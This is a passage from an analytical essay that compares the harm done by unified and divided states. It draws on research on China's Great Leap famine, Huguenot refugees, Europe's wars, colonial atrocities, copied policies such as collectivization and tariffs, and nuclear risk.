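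The table shows their figures for the 19 provinces they study, beside Fan and colleagues' estimates of national famine deaths in the year after each harvest.

| Harvest | Output (million tons) | Share the state took | Grain left per villager (kg) | Famine deaths the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 133 | 15% | 285 | About 1 million |
| 1958 | 142 | 19% | 289 | 4.1 million |
| 1959 | 123 | 24% | 237 | 10.1 million |
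| 1960 | 106 | 19% | 221 | About 2 million |

The true average was probably lower, because the calculation counts all grain left in the villages as food, though some had to go to seed and animals. If a fifth went to these uses, the 1959 average drops to about 1,860 calories. He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, use county records and find a much lower average of less than 165 kilograms per person in the famine years, or about 1,600 calories. Part of the difference may be grain that the state sold back to villages, which Meng and colleagues count as food the villages kept. The minimum of 804 calories also looks low for people doing farm work through a winter. But if villagers had shared 1,600 calories equally, hunger would have been widespread without killing ten million people in a year. Food must have been very unequally distributed among villagers. The table supports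 this, since the 1960 harvest left them less grain than the 1959 harvest but far fewer people died.

Meng and colleagues also found that provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates than the others in the famine years, but about the same rates in ordinary years. During the famine, a province with 10 percent more grain per person had about 1.4 percent more deaths the following year. Because officials had falsified so many reports, the researchers predicted each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these factors related to harvests before and after the Leap.

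The same pattern appears in the 1990 census, which shows how many people born in each year were still alive. Among 511 counties, those with better conditions for growing grain had unusually few survivors born during the famine. Sichuan, the most populous province and one of the worst hit, is missing from the provincial sample, but it fits the pattern because it normally grew a surplus. Poor provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu also suffered badly, so the rule has large exceptions.

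### How a quota can starve the better farmland

Meng and colleagues argue that productive regions suffered more because of how the state set its quotas. At the start of each year, planners in Beijing estimated the coming harvest from the latest figures they had verified, which were often at least two years old. They then claimed nearly all of the estimated harvest beyond what villagers needed for food and seed. Fertile regions therefore owed a larger share of their crop, and the amount hardly changed if the harvest failed.

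Suppose two regions with equal populations expect to harvest 300 and 220 kilograms per person. Each person needs 160, and each region must deliver everything it expects to have above 180, so the quotas are 120 and 40. Both harvests then come in 15 percent short, at 255 and 187. The table shows the results under this rule and three others. The state's share is the total it takes from one person in each region.

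| Rule in the bad year | Richer region keeps | Poorer region keeps | State collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amounts | 135 | 147 | 160 |
| Fixed shares of the harvest | 153 | 153 | 136 |
| Everything above 180 | 180 | 180 | 82 |
| Everything above 160 | 160 | 160 | 122 |

The two regions grow 442 kilograms of grain for every pair of people, who need only 320. Yet both starve when the government takes fixed amounts, and the richer region starves more because 15 percent of a large harvest is a larger loss than 15 percent of a small one. If two more regions of the same size had normal harvests and kept 180 kilograms per person, the average across all four would be just over the 160 each person needs, but half of the villagers would still be short of food. The other rules protect villages by leaving less grain for cities and exports, which is one reason the government might not have wanted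 them.

Another, better reason for fixed amounts was that village leaders knew far more about their harvests than Beijing did and could misreport them. They had often understated output to keep grain for themselves and their neighbors, and sometimes overstated it to win favor. A quota that didn't depend on the current year's report gave them no reason to lie in it. Meng and colleagues add that the government was poorly equipped to adjust quotas quickly anyway, because communications were bad, the purges of 1957 had removed statisticians, and a committee of about seven men made nearly all the decisions.

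"Divided States, Unified Empires and the Size of Government-Made Disasters" estimates how many deaths the rule caused. It calculates the harvest planners would have expected from each province, based on output two years earlier and recent growth, then subtracts the likely actual harvest to get the production gap. Death rates were roughly flat when the harvest met expectations and rose as it fell further short. The paper estimates that the gaps explain 32 to 43 percent of the famine's excess deaths, depending on what else the calculation takes into account.

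That result depended on the unequal burden on fertile provinces. The average gap in the famine years was only about 15 kilograms per person, and the model predicts that deaths would have been close to normal if every province had faced that average. The estimates combine the effects of taking too much and sending help too late, because the data can't separate the two. Meng and colleagues describe the calculation as crude, and it leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes.

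### Who knew what

Fan and colleagues dispute the idea that the system was inherently rigid. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces whose harvests fell tended to deliver less grain. When the Yangtze flooded in 1954, Hubei's deliveries fell from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons, and the province received 0.45 million tons from elsewhere. Fan and colleagues conclude that Beijing could adjust quotas when it knew about a bad harvest, and that in 1959 and 1960 it didn't know.

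The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Meng and colleagues estimate that in ordinary years, villagers kept about half a kilogram less grain for each kilogram by which a harvest fell short of expectations, and the state bore the other half of the loss. During the famine, they estimate, villagers bore about 0.7 kilograms and the state only 0.3. The quotas were always partly rigid, and they became more rigid when the state stopped receiving accurate reports.

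Fan and colleagues compared two kinds of grain movement to test what Beijing knew. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages. After 1958, the officials no longer had to tell Beijing how much they sold. By 1959 at the latest, provinces with more severe famine were selling more grain back, but Beijing did not systematically take less grain from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Provincial officials seem to have known about the famine roughly two years before Beijing acted on it.

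This shows that the two levels of government behaved differently, but not necessarily that they knew different things. Leaders who knew about the hunger but cared more about feeding cities and paying for machinery would have produced the same pattern. Fan and colleagues think that unlikely, because peasants were the party's main supporters and Mao knew that famines had brought down dynasties. Yet they mention that a few local officials reported grain shortages in 1959. Beijing told these officials to solve the problem themselves, and months later they reported that they had. At the least, the leaders ignored warnings they could have followed up.

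Accurate figures existed in some places. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics office, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders and to keep the true numbers in case Beijing asked for them later. The government had also closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and the newspapers were celebrating record harvests.

### Ambition and fear

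Local officials exaggerated their harvests, some perhaps to win promotion, and then had to deliver grain to match. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked just below. Alternates had more to gain from promotion, because full members already had the privileges of high rank and little chance of entering the Politburo, the much smaller body above. Kung and Chen found that alternates collected about 3 percent more excess grain, which was associated with 1.11 extra deaths per thousand people, and that rank alone explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

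These numbers are now weak evidence. In a 2023 notice, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned of possible errors, including wrongly calculated indicators, that make the core findings of *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* "unreliable". The original data are no longer available. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) had already revisited the question with a different design, comparing officials who had only just become full members with those who had only just missed. These officials should be similar in most other respects, so a difference in their behavior is more likely to come from rank itself. The difference in grain collection near that dividing line was three times as large as the average difference between the two groups. This is better evidence for the career explanation, but there were few provincial leaders to compare and even fewer near the line.

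The evidence on fear covers many more places. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957–1958, the party branded nearly half a million people as enemies, many of them local officials who had criticized its policies, including grain collection. He and Wu gathered the number of victims from the histories of about 1,400 counties. They used difference-in-differences, the method Kung and Ma applied to piracy, to test whether counties with more victims changed more once the Leap began.

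Counties that had purged more people took more grain and had more deaths. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to leave villagers less than 165 kilograms of grain per person. Its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand rather than 26, a difference equal to roughly a seventh of the excess mortality. Officials in counties with more victims were also more likely to report exaggerated harvests. Counties with more and fewer victims had followed similar trends before 1957, so an older difference is less likely to explain the result. About a third of the counties have no purge figures, but they look much like the others and had similar death rates during the Leap.

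Exaggeration sometimes started with the central government, which in 1958 gave most counties a grain yield target based on their location. In *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, Liu and Zhou (2019) compared counties near the boundaries between target zones, where the land was similar but the targets differed. They found that higher targets led to excessive grain collection and then to famine. Officials on the side with the higher target were under more pressure to claim an impossible harvest, whatever they believed.

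### Why some provinces escaped the worst

Every province had communes, quotas and the same leaders in Beijing, but death rates differed enormously. According to *Great Chinese Famine*, an encyclopedia article, 18 percent of the population died in Anhui, 13 percent in Sichuan and 8 percent in Hunan. Fan and colleagues give lower figures for the worst provinces, between 5 and 10 percent. He and Wu find that death rates rose only modestly in Shanxi and in Jiangxi, which borders Anhui. If every province had matched Anhui's reported death rate, the famine would have killed about 117 million people.

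Since the provinces shared a national government, its policies alone can't explain these differences. Some came from the land and the quotas, as Meng and colleagues argue. They also tested several signs of political zeal, such as attendance at communal kitchens and growth in steel output, and found that a combined measure barely predicted deaths after accounting for productivity. But they had these measures for only 17 provinces, and a provincial average can hide large differences between counties. The purge records capture some of those differences and do show an effect.

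Exaggeration alone only partly predicted how severe a province's famine was. Jilin exaggerated the least of the 22 provinces and had only a modest famine, but Shandong exaggerated three times as much as Sichuan and lost a smaller share of its people.

Local ties could protect people. He and Wu cite a 2022 study by Cao, Xu and Zhang that found fewer famine deaths in counties with stronger clans, and their own data show the same pattern. Clan ties may have made officials less willing to take their relatives' last grain, or helped families hide and share it. He and Wu also cite a 2021 study by Kung and Zhou that found fewer deaths in counties where Central Committee members were born. Their own data show an effect in the same direction, but it is too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

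A cautious provincial leader could therefore limit the deaths in his province, much as a separate state might have, but he couldn't refuse the quotas or close the border to grain shipments.

### A national granary with no way out

A single government over many regions can be a great advantage in a famine. After the floods of 1954, Beijing took about 3.5 million extra tons of grain from unaffected areas to feed the flooded ones. Ten independent kings would have had to negotiate that transfer, and some might have refused. In 1959 the government used the same power to take grain from starving provinces and send it to cities, to better-fed provinces and abroad. *Grain exports and the causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2020) studies the exports by comparing counties that specialized in different crops, since a rise in exports of one crop put more pressure on the places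 that grew it. He and Wu cite the paper's estimate that 27 percent fewer people would have died in 1960 if the government had collected grain as it did in 1957.

China's provinces competed in 1958 to please the same leader, who rewarded the largest claims. They copied one another's errors, whereas Hume thought rival states would check them. Their mistakes were therefore highly correlated, even though each official made his own decision to lie.

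The government stopped peasants from migrating, so most of them had to live on whatever their collective distributed. If people in the example's two hungry regions had been free to walk to the two fortunate ones, many could have found food there. Infectious disease usually kills a large share of famine victims, because refugees crowd together and carry it with them. It played only a small part in China, partly because the restrictions limited movement and partly because of earlier public health work and the use of DDT.

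Peasants had also lost the right to withdraw from the collectives in 1958. The economist Justin Lin argued that this removed an important check on shirking, because hard workers could no longer threaten to leave. An and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it played only a minor part in the fall in output. The right to leave a starving county probably mattered more.

### How it ended

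Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response to summer 1960, but Fan and colleagues find no nationwide relief until early 1961. News of Xinyang reached Mao on October 24, 1960. He sent other leaders to investigate the countryside. He also asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back, apparently because he no longer trusted official reports. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in early 1961 in his home area of Hunan and came back convinced that the famine was real and widespread.

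Once the leaders accepted this, they acted quickly. They lowered the quotas, sent millions of workers back to the villages and raised grain imports from 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.81 million in 1961. Families cooked for themselves again and planted sweet potatoes on small private plots. Officials often ignored black-market trade in food, which moved grain to hungry areas without planning from Beijing. Deaths fell to about a fifth of the previous year's number, largely because of relief, but also because many of the weakest people had already died.

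The government could have taken most of these measures a year earlier. Fan and colleagues report that state granaries held 16.5 million tons in 1960, enough to give 100 million people the minimum ration for a year. Some of that grain was already committed to the cities, but the government could have released part of it without buying any abroad. Meng and colleagues say that the government eventually drew 30 million tons from its reserves, so the size of the stocks is uncertain. Central control let the government organize relief quickly, as it had the communes, but nobody below Mao could safely start the relief.

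The leaders learned from the disaster. They kept the quota system, but the state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent in 1965, and it stayed below 20 percent for the next two decades. Grain output per person dropped by 5 to 10 percent several times in later years without causing another famine. The political changes were less lasting. At a meeting of 7,000 officials in 1962, party members criticized Mao as never before, and Liu took over much of his influence. But four years later Mao began the Cultural Revolution, partly to remove Liu.

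### The outside world

China had a warning from the Soviet Union, where collectivization, the model for China's own, had ended in famine in 1932–33. Mao knew this, and in 1957 he told party officials not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain from the peasants. China then moved people off the land even faster than Stalin had. According to *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016), the Soviet urban population grew from 26 to 38 million between 1928 and 1933, or about 8 percent a year, while China's grew by 15 percent in 1959 alone. The warning failed because China's leaders believed, after reports of record harvests in 1958, that their policy differed from the Soviet one in the ways that mattered.

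Foreign governments did little to cause the famine directly. Chinese propagandists later blamed the grain exports on Soviet demands for debt repayment, but Fan and colleagues note that pressure to repay appeared only after 1961. Foreigners also did little to expose the famine. The American journalist Edgar Snow, who toured China in 1960, wrote that he had seen no starving people.

Other countries helped to end the famine once Beijing was ready to buy grain. Most of China's grain imports in 1961 came from Canada and Australia, which sold the grain commercially. Their farmers had surpluses in 1959 and 1960 as well, so the Chinese government delayed the shipments by refusing to admit that it needed them.

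Very few people escaped abroad. In the spring of 1962, guards on the Guangdong side of the Hong Kong border briefly stopped turning people back, and tens of thousands crossed. The British colonial police feared that the city could not house them and sent many home.

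## What rival states prevented and what they caused

The people who walked into Hong Kong in 1962 were among the few victims of the Great Leap who lived near a border they could cross. Europe had dozens of such borders, so its history offers the best evidence on whether neighboring states limit the harm from one ruler's mistakes, and on how much harm they cause when they fight each other.

### A second court for Columbus

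Columbus asked John II of Portugal for ships around 1484. The king's advisers rejected the plan, so Columbus moved to Castile, where a royal commission also advised against it. His brother failed to interest the kings of England and France. Queen Isabella dismissed Columbus again in January 1492, then changed her mind and sent a messenger after him.

The experts who turned Columbus down were right. He put Japan about 2,400 nautical miles west of the Canary Islands, but the true distance is more than 10,000. He and his crews would have died at sea if an unknown continent had not been in the way. The Elysian's *Multi-country civilizations are good, actually* (2025) notes that scholars at both courts saw the error. It suggests that Isabella and her husband Ferdinand took the gamble anyway because the voyage was cheap compared with the possible reward. As in Sah's polyarchy, a second court gave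 another chance to a project that was bad given what people knew in 1492, though it turned out well by luck.

Rivalry may also have mattered less than Diamond's version suggests. In 1500 a Portuguese fleet bound for India sailed far out into the Atlantic and landed in Brazil. If Isabella had kept refusing to back Columbus, Europeans would probably have reached the Americas within a decade or so anyway.

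Columbus's voyage is the usual example of what rivalry between states made possible, and it led to one of the largest population collapses in history. Estimates of how many people lived in the Americas in 1492 vary widely, but by the middle of the seventeenth century the Indigenous population had probably fallen by more than half, and many historians think by about 90 percent. Most of the deaths were from diseases that any lasting contact would have brought, although conquest and forced labor made the losses worse. Columbus was also not escaping a disaster when he went from one royal court to another, so his case is weak evidence that rivals limit the harm a government does.

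### The Huguenots

A better test came in 1685, when Louis XIV of France revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had allowed French Protestants, known as Huguenots, to practice their religion since 1598. His government closed their churches and schools and tried to force them to convert. Louis expected only debtors and people without property or skills to leave. People who tried to leave risked life imprisonment, slavery or death, but about 200,000 fled, according to Hornung (2014) in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*.

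Three weeks after the revocation, Frederick William of Brandenburg-Prussia invited the Huguenots to his territories, which had about 1.5 million people. He offered them abandoned houses, business loans and fifteen years without most taxes. Between 16,000 and 20,000 came, and by the early eighteenth century Huguenots made up as much as a fifth of Berlin's population. According to a 1751 list, they introduced 46 trades to Brandenburg, though the list's author worked on the king's orders and may have flattered royal policy.

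Hornung measured the Huguenots' long-term effect by combining lists of Huguenot settlers in 1700 with records of 750 textile manufactories in 1802. With the same number of workers and looms and the same value of materials, manufactories produced about 1.5 percent more for each additional percentage point of Huguenots in the town's population a century earlier. The average town with a Huguenot colony was 5.8 percent Huguenot, which corresponds to about 9 percent more output than in a town with none.

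Because the refugees may simply have gone to towns with good prospects, Hornung used population losses from the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), when plague emptied some towns more than others. Prussian rulers steered refugees toward places that needed people, so these losses help predict where Huguenots settled. Hornung argues that the losses had little to do with a town's economic strength. This method roughly doubles the estimate, to about 3.4 percent more output per percentage point, but it uses only 57 towns and wartime losses predict settlement weakly, so the lower figure is safer.

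The benefits came slowly. Prussian rulers subsidized many Huguenot workshops that made luxuries few local people wanted, and these workshops often closed when the subsidies ended. Hornung thinks the lasting gain came from local apprentices who learned the refugees' methods. In a later study of early modern Berlin, Hornung (2019) found that textile production grew where the Huguenot population grew.

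Prussia profited from Louis's mistake, and the refugees escaped persecution. But roughly three in four French Protestants stayed behind, and most of them formally converted under pressure. France lost skilled workers to rival countries, but its government still waited until 1787 to restore Protestants' civil status. In February 1686, only a few months after inviting Huguenots to Prussia, Frederick William began to turn away those without skills.

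### Writers and their censors

Writers had an advantage over weavers because a book could cross a border even when its author could not. *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (Mokyr, 2005) describes Europe's failure to silence writers as a coordination failure. No European country was always tolerant, but to suppress an idea, all the authorities had to ban it at the same time, and Catholic and Protestant rulers could not agree on what to ban.

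Pierre Bayle, a skeptical French philosopher, lost his teaching post when the government closed his Protestant academy in 1681. He moved to Rotterdam. When the public hangman burned one of his books in Paris, the publicity won it more readers. In 1723 the king of Prussia ordered the philosopher Christian Wolff to leave the country within 48 hours or be hanged. Wolff found a post in Marburg, and the next king invited him back in 1740.

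To measure how common such moves were, Mokyr collected the biographies of 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. About 35.5 percent died outside the state where they were born, or 17.3 percent if Germany, Italy and Britain each count as one country. By the first measure, the share was 50 percent for people born between 1500 and 1550, who lived through the worst religious persecution, and 24 percent for those born a century later. Mokyr thinks the share fell because rulers learned that persecution was pointless when its targets could leave.

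These figures show that educated Europeans could move, but not that most of them were fleeing. Many moved to study or to take a better job, and Mokyr admits that the reasons are hard to separate. His sample also has too few Chinese scholars to compare Europe with China. The fall in movement only weakly supports his theory, because a rise would also have fitted it, as a sign that more people were using their freedom to leave.

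Letters crossed borders even more easily than people. In *The Republic of Letters and the Rise of the West*, Melillo, Pascali and colleagues (2026) study the network of scholars who wrote to one another across Europe. They divided the continent into 1,453 areas and found that the number of applied scientists and inventors in an area nearly doubled about three decades after its first contact with the network. To account for the possibility that scholars wrote mainly to places that were already flourishing, they used changes in postal routes between related aristocrats, who often brought one another into the network. The finding supports Mokyr's view that Europe benefited from being one market for ideas. It doesn't test whether that market needed many governments, since scholars in a single tolerant empire could have written the same letters.

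In his Nobel lecture slides, Mokyr (2025) still lists freedom of movement among the four conditions that matter most for innovation. But when a scholar escaped, someone else could suffer for it. Bayle's brother died in a French jail, reportedly because the authorities couldn't catch Bayle himself.

### Nowhere safe to go

Fleeing a country protects people only if another government lets them in and then leaves them alone. Isabella and Ferdinand expelled the Jews from Spain in 1492, the same year Isabella paid for Columbus's voyage. Tens of thousands went to Portugal, where the king charged them for a temporary stay. His successor forced most of them to convert in 1497. Michael Servetus, a Spanish theologian who denied the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553, and the Protestant authorities in Geneva burned him at the stake later that year. Mokyr considers such cases exceptions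 and says the victims were careless.

China had neighbors too, but they offered little refuge. When the scholar Zhu Shunshui fled after the fall of the Ming, the authorities in what is now Vietnam imprisoned him. Japan twice refused to let him stay before accepting him.

The worst failure came in the 1930s. Germany's government wanted its Jews to leave, but when delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France in July 1938, almost none offered to take more refugees. In 1939 the liner *St. Louis* carried 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees, from Hamburg to Havana. Cuba admitted 28 of them and the United States refused the others, so the ship returned to Europe. Britain took 288 passengers. France, Belgium and the Netherlands took 620, of whom 254 died in the Holocaust after Germany conquered those countries in 1940. More than half of Germany's Jews left before the government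 banned emigration in 1941. Many of the others had nowhere to go because so many countries refused refugees at the same time, and this correlated error made the persecution far deadlier.

Being able to leave can save lives even in a famine. In Ireland, which London then governed, a potato disease destroyed crops from 1845, and official relief fell far short. About a million of the island's 8.5 million people died by 1852, but at least another million left, mostly for Britain and North America. The death toll would surely have been higher if those emigrants had been unable to leave, as China's peasants were in 1960. But the poorest often couldn't pay for the voyage.

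### Two Germanies and the limits of comparison

People can also compare their own government with a neighboring state's. Germany was divided between a communist East and a capitalist West from 1949 to 1990. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) reports that by the late 1980s West Germans had much higher incomes and longer lives than East Germans, although East German output is hard to measure without market prices.

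The division of Germany is a weaker natural experiment than many people assume. The Allies drew the line along existing state and provincial borders, and the two sides already differed before the war. In 1925, blue-collar workers made up 35.6 percent of the labor force in western counties and about 47 percent in eastern ones. In the election of December 1924, the Communists won about 5 percent of the vote in the west and almost twice that in the east. The war and the occupation then affected the two halves differently, and about a fifth of East Germans moved west before 1961. Becker and colleagues argue that those who left probably had different political and economic views from those who stayed.

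These differences make it impossible to say exactly how much of the gap communism caused. But they are unlikely to explain most of it, because the future East was hardly backward in 1925, when it had a larger share of its workers in manufacturing than the West.

In 1961 the East German government built the Berlin Wall to stop its people from leaving. At least 140 people died at the Wall over the next 28 years. Most East Germans could still watch West German television, so they knew how people lived there long before they could do anything about it. The regime collapsed in 1989, after Hungary had opened its border with Austria and Moscow had shown that it would not send troops. An essay from the Cato Institute argues that the West's example played an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. It probably did, but the collapse took four decades to come, and it could not have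 happened so quickly in the end without the change of policy in Moscow.

The Cato essay also notes that rivals can remove a regime by force, as the Allies did with Nazi Germany. Two smaller wars are clearer cases of a neighbor shortening a government's disaster. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital within two weeks, which ended the mass killing. A few months later, Tanzanian troops overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. Both countries invaded mainly in response to attacks on their own territory. Rivalries between other countries also helped the Khmer Rouge. China, which had armed them, attacked Vietnam to punish it for the invasion, and the United States supported their bid to keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations.

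### The cost in wars

A state whose army can overthrow a neighboring tyrant can also use it to start a war that kills millions. The table gives rounded death tolls for the Thirty Years War and the two world wars, including civilians who died of hunger and disease. Historians' estimates vary widely.

| War | Total deaths | Share of Europe's population | Share of the world's population | One of the worst-hit areas |
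|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years War, 1618–1648 | 5–8 million | 5–8% | 1–1.5% | Holy Roman Empire: about 15–35% |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15–20 million | About 3% | About 1% | Serbia: about a sixth or more |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 70–85 million | 7–8% | 3–4% | Poland: about a sixth |

The European shares for the world wars count only deaths in Europe. About half of the deaths in the Second World War happened in Europe, and China alone lost 15 to 20 million people.

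Koyama describes Europe as relatively free of shocks that affected the whole continent, with the Black Death and the Thirty Years War as the exceptions. During that war, the Prussian towns in Hornung's records lost an average of 54 percent of their people, and Brandenburg and its neighboring territories did not regain their prewar population until the middle of the eighteenth century. So the Huguenots who helped repopulate Prussia were partly repairing the war's damage.

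The Thirty Years War began as a revolt inside the Holy Roman Empire, so we can't blame all of it on rival states. But outside powers prolonged it. The emperor made peace with most of the German princes in 1635. France openly entered the war that year to weaken the emperor's family, the Habsburgs, and the fighting went on for another thirteen years.

By share of population, the Second World War was at least as deadly for Europe as the Great Leap famine was for China, even on the highest estimate of the famine's deaths. Some of the killing was a government's deliberate policy, and borders protected people from it only as long as that government's army couldn't cross them. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, of whom only about 165,000 were German. Most of the others lived in countries it had conquered or controlled.

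Napoleon and Hitler both went to war to bring much of Europe under one government. A defender of division can blame these wars on the attempt to unite, and a defender of empire can reply that a lasting union would have prevented them. But a region with many armed states will always contain some rulers who are tempted to conquer the rest, so the risk of such wars is a drawback of division, even if the conqueror's aim is to end it.

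### Harm to other continents

Counting only deaths in Europe leaves out people European states killed elsewhere. Between 1501 and 1866, slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships crossing the Atlantic. About 1.8 million died during the crossing, and many others died in slave raids, on the march to the coast or on plantations.

Koyama reports Scheidel's view that European states expanded overseas mainly because they competed with each other, and that a surviving Roman Empire would not have made the same effort. If Scheidel is right, the slave trade was partly a result of division. However, Portuguese traders dominated the trade for its first century and a half, before they faced much competition from other Europeans. Plantation owners would also have wanted cheap labor if a single emperor had ruled Europe and its American colonies. Competition therefore probably made the trade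 larger, but slavery did not depend on competition.

Rivalry made the Atlantic slave trade harder to end. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, but ships from other countries carried roughly three million more people across the Atlantic in the following decades. The British navy and British diplomats spent much of that time trying to stop them. A single government could have banned the whole trade at once, but if it had protected the trade instead, there would have been no foreign navy to interfere.

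Competition also helped King Leopold II of Belgium acquire the Congo Free State in 1885. The major powers recognized his claim partly because each preferred him to a stronger rival. He ruled it as his personal possession until 1908, and his agents took hostages, killed villagers and cut off hands to make people collect rubber. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of its decline are very uncertain, ranging from one million to more than ten million people. They include deaths from disease and hunger, and some also include the fall in births.

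Inside the Congo, Leopold had no competitor. Some villagers fled across the river to French territory, but from 1899 French companies there used many of the same methods. Foreign critics helped end his rule. In 1904 the British consul Roger Casement published a report on the abuses, and the journalist E. D. Morel led an international campaign that pressed Belgium to take the colony from its king. Rivalry between states helped Leopold gain power over the Congo and later helped remove him, but millions may have died in between.

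British India was itself a unified empire. During the famine of 1876–1878, the government kept relief spending low and let merchants go on exporting grain. Probably between five and ten million people died. Drought and official policy caused the famine, and competition with other European states had little to do with it.

War between empires played a much larger part in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million of the province's roughly 60 million people. Japan had conquered Burma, which had supplied Bengal with rice. British officials removed boats and rice from the coast so that an invading army couldn't use them, and the government in London was slow to provide ships for food. Inflation and inadequate relief inside Bengal made the shortage deadlier.

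Competition therefore does more to explain why Europeans acquired colonies than how they governed them. Unified empires also harmed outsiders. When the Qing conquered the Zunghars in the 1750s, war and smallpox killed most of them.

According to a column on VoxEU, scholars broadly agree that Europe's rival states did great harm through war and protectionism but brought larger benefits in the very long run. This judgment is about economic growth, and most victims of the slave trade and the Congo Free State never shared in that growth.

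### Copied policies

Rival states also adopt one another's harmful policies. From 1929 the Soviet government forced peasants onto collective farms and took much of their grain, and a famine followed in 1932–1933. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, find that Ukraine produced enough food in 1932 to avoid famine. Death rates in 1933 were higher where more ethnic Ukrainians lived, even outside Ukraine. They did not depend on how much food a region could produce, unlike in China, where the more fertile provinces suffered more.

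Markevich and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about seven million people, more than 4 percent of the Soviet population. Ukrainians were about a fifth of the population but about 40 percent of the dead. Naumenko notes in *Stalin's Famine* that researchers still disagree about whether the government targeted Ukrainians because of their ethnicity. Restrictions on migration also raised the death toll, as they later did in China.

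Despite this famine, collective farming spread to much of the communist world. Moscow pressed Eastern European governments to adopt it after 1948, and China, North Korea and North Vietnam introduced it in the 1950s. Yugoslavia and Poland later let peasants leave the collectives, and neither had a mass famine. Yugoslavia did so in 1953, five years after it broke with Moscow, and Poland in 1956, when it gained more freedom from Soviet control.

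Those reversals are among the best evidence that independent governments can limit a shared mistake. But China was also independent, and it went further than its Soviet advisers recommended. The two great famines were 26 years apart, so the copied policy didn't cause famine in both countries at once. In the correlation formula, mistakes that spread this slowly increase the total harm without making one decade much worse than the others. The interval also gave later governments time to learn from earlier failures, as Yugoslavia and Poland did, though China didn't.

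Trade barriers spread much faster in the 1930s. In June 1930 the United States raised its tariffs through the Smoot-Hawley Act, although more than a thousand economists had signed a petition against it. Canada, Italy, Spain and others retaliated. Britain, which had long favored free trade, adopted a general tariff in 1932. Between 1929 and 1933 the value of world trade fell by about two-thirds and its volume by at least a quarter. Tariffs contributed to this fall, but the collapse in prices and incomes during the Great Depression accounted for much of it.

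A government that doubted tariffs were wise still had a political reason to retaliate once a neighbor had shut out its exports, even if everyone would have been better off without any tariffs. A single government would have had less reason to tax trade among its own provinces. So dividing a region among rival states can produce correlated errors that a single government would avoid.

Division helped countries correct another shared mistake in the same decade. Most major economies had tied their currencies to gold, which limited how far governments could ease credit during the slump. Britain abandoned gold in 1931, and other countries left at different times over the next five years. Those that left early generally recovered sooner than France, which stayed on gold until 1936. A world government that kept every country on gold would have had no such comparison to learn from.

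### Does division still make disasters smaller?

Political division limits most disasters that governments impose on their own people. The Soviet famine killed more than 4 percent of the country's population but little more than 1 percent of Europe's, even if we count every victim as European. Borders also kept the Cambodian killings and the persecution of the Huguenots from spreading to most neighboring peoples.

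War greatly reduces this advantage. Between 1600 and 2000 Europe had four general wars that each killed at least 2 percent of its people: the three in the table and the wars of revolutionary France and Napoleon (1792–1815). By mid-range estimates, they killed an average of about 5 percent each. That works out to a loss of about 0.5 percent per decade, the same as the emperor's expected loss in the example of the ten kings.

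In that example, if a general war happens about once a century, it would have to kill about 7 percent of the region's people for division to be as volatile as unity. Europe's general wars killed a smaller share on average. But if the kings also copy one another half the time, the threshold falls to about 5 percent, which is roughly what those wars killed, and division no longer has an advantage in avoiding large losses.

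This calculation favors unity because it assumes that the empire never has a civil war. China lost perhaps a sixth of its people in the fall of the Ming, and the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864 killed 20 to 30 million. Adding such wars to the emperor's losses would make unity look worse again. European history therefore supports the claim that rival states usually contain the harm from one government's domestic orders, but not the broader claim that people in a divided region are safe from very large disasters.

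Nuclear weapons make the broader claim harder to defend. Nine states now hold about 12,000 warheads, and the United States and Russia have nearly 90 percent of them. The great powers have not fought a direct, full-scale war with one another since 1945, and many scholars think fear of nuclear war is a major reason. The weapons may have made such wars rarer while making the worst possible war far deadlier.

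If a nuclear war would kill half the people in the ten kingdoms and had only a 1 percent chance of happening each decade, it would add 0.5 percentage points to the expected loss per decade, as much as Europe's four general wars did. The standard deviation would rise to about 5 percent, more than twice the emperor's. Assuming the kings' other mistakes are independent, division remains steadier than unity only if the chance of nuclear war is below about one in 600 per decade. It is hard to be confident that the real chance has been that low. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over missiles in Cuba, and in 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm.

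Borders would also offer less protection in a nuclear war than they did in earlier wars. Climate modelers led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that smoke from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people, most of them in countries that took no part. Other researchers think the fires would send much less smoke into the upper atmosphere. If Xia's estimate is even roughly right, a nuclear war resembles the escaped pathogen in the earlier example, and more states increase the danger.

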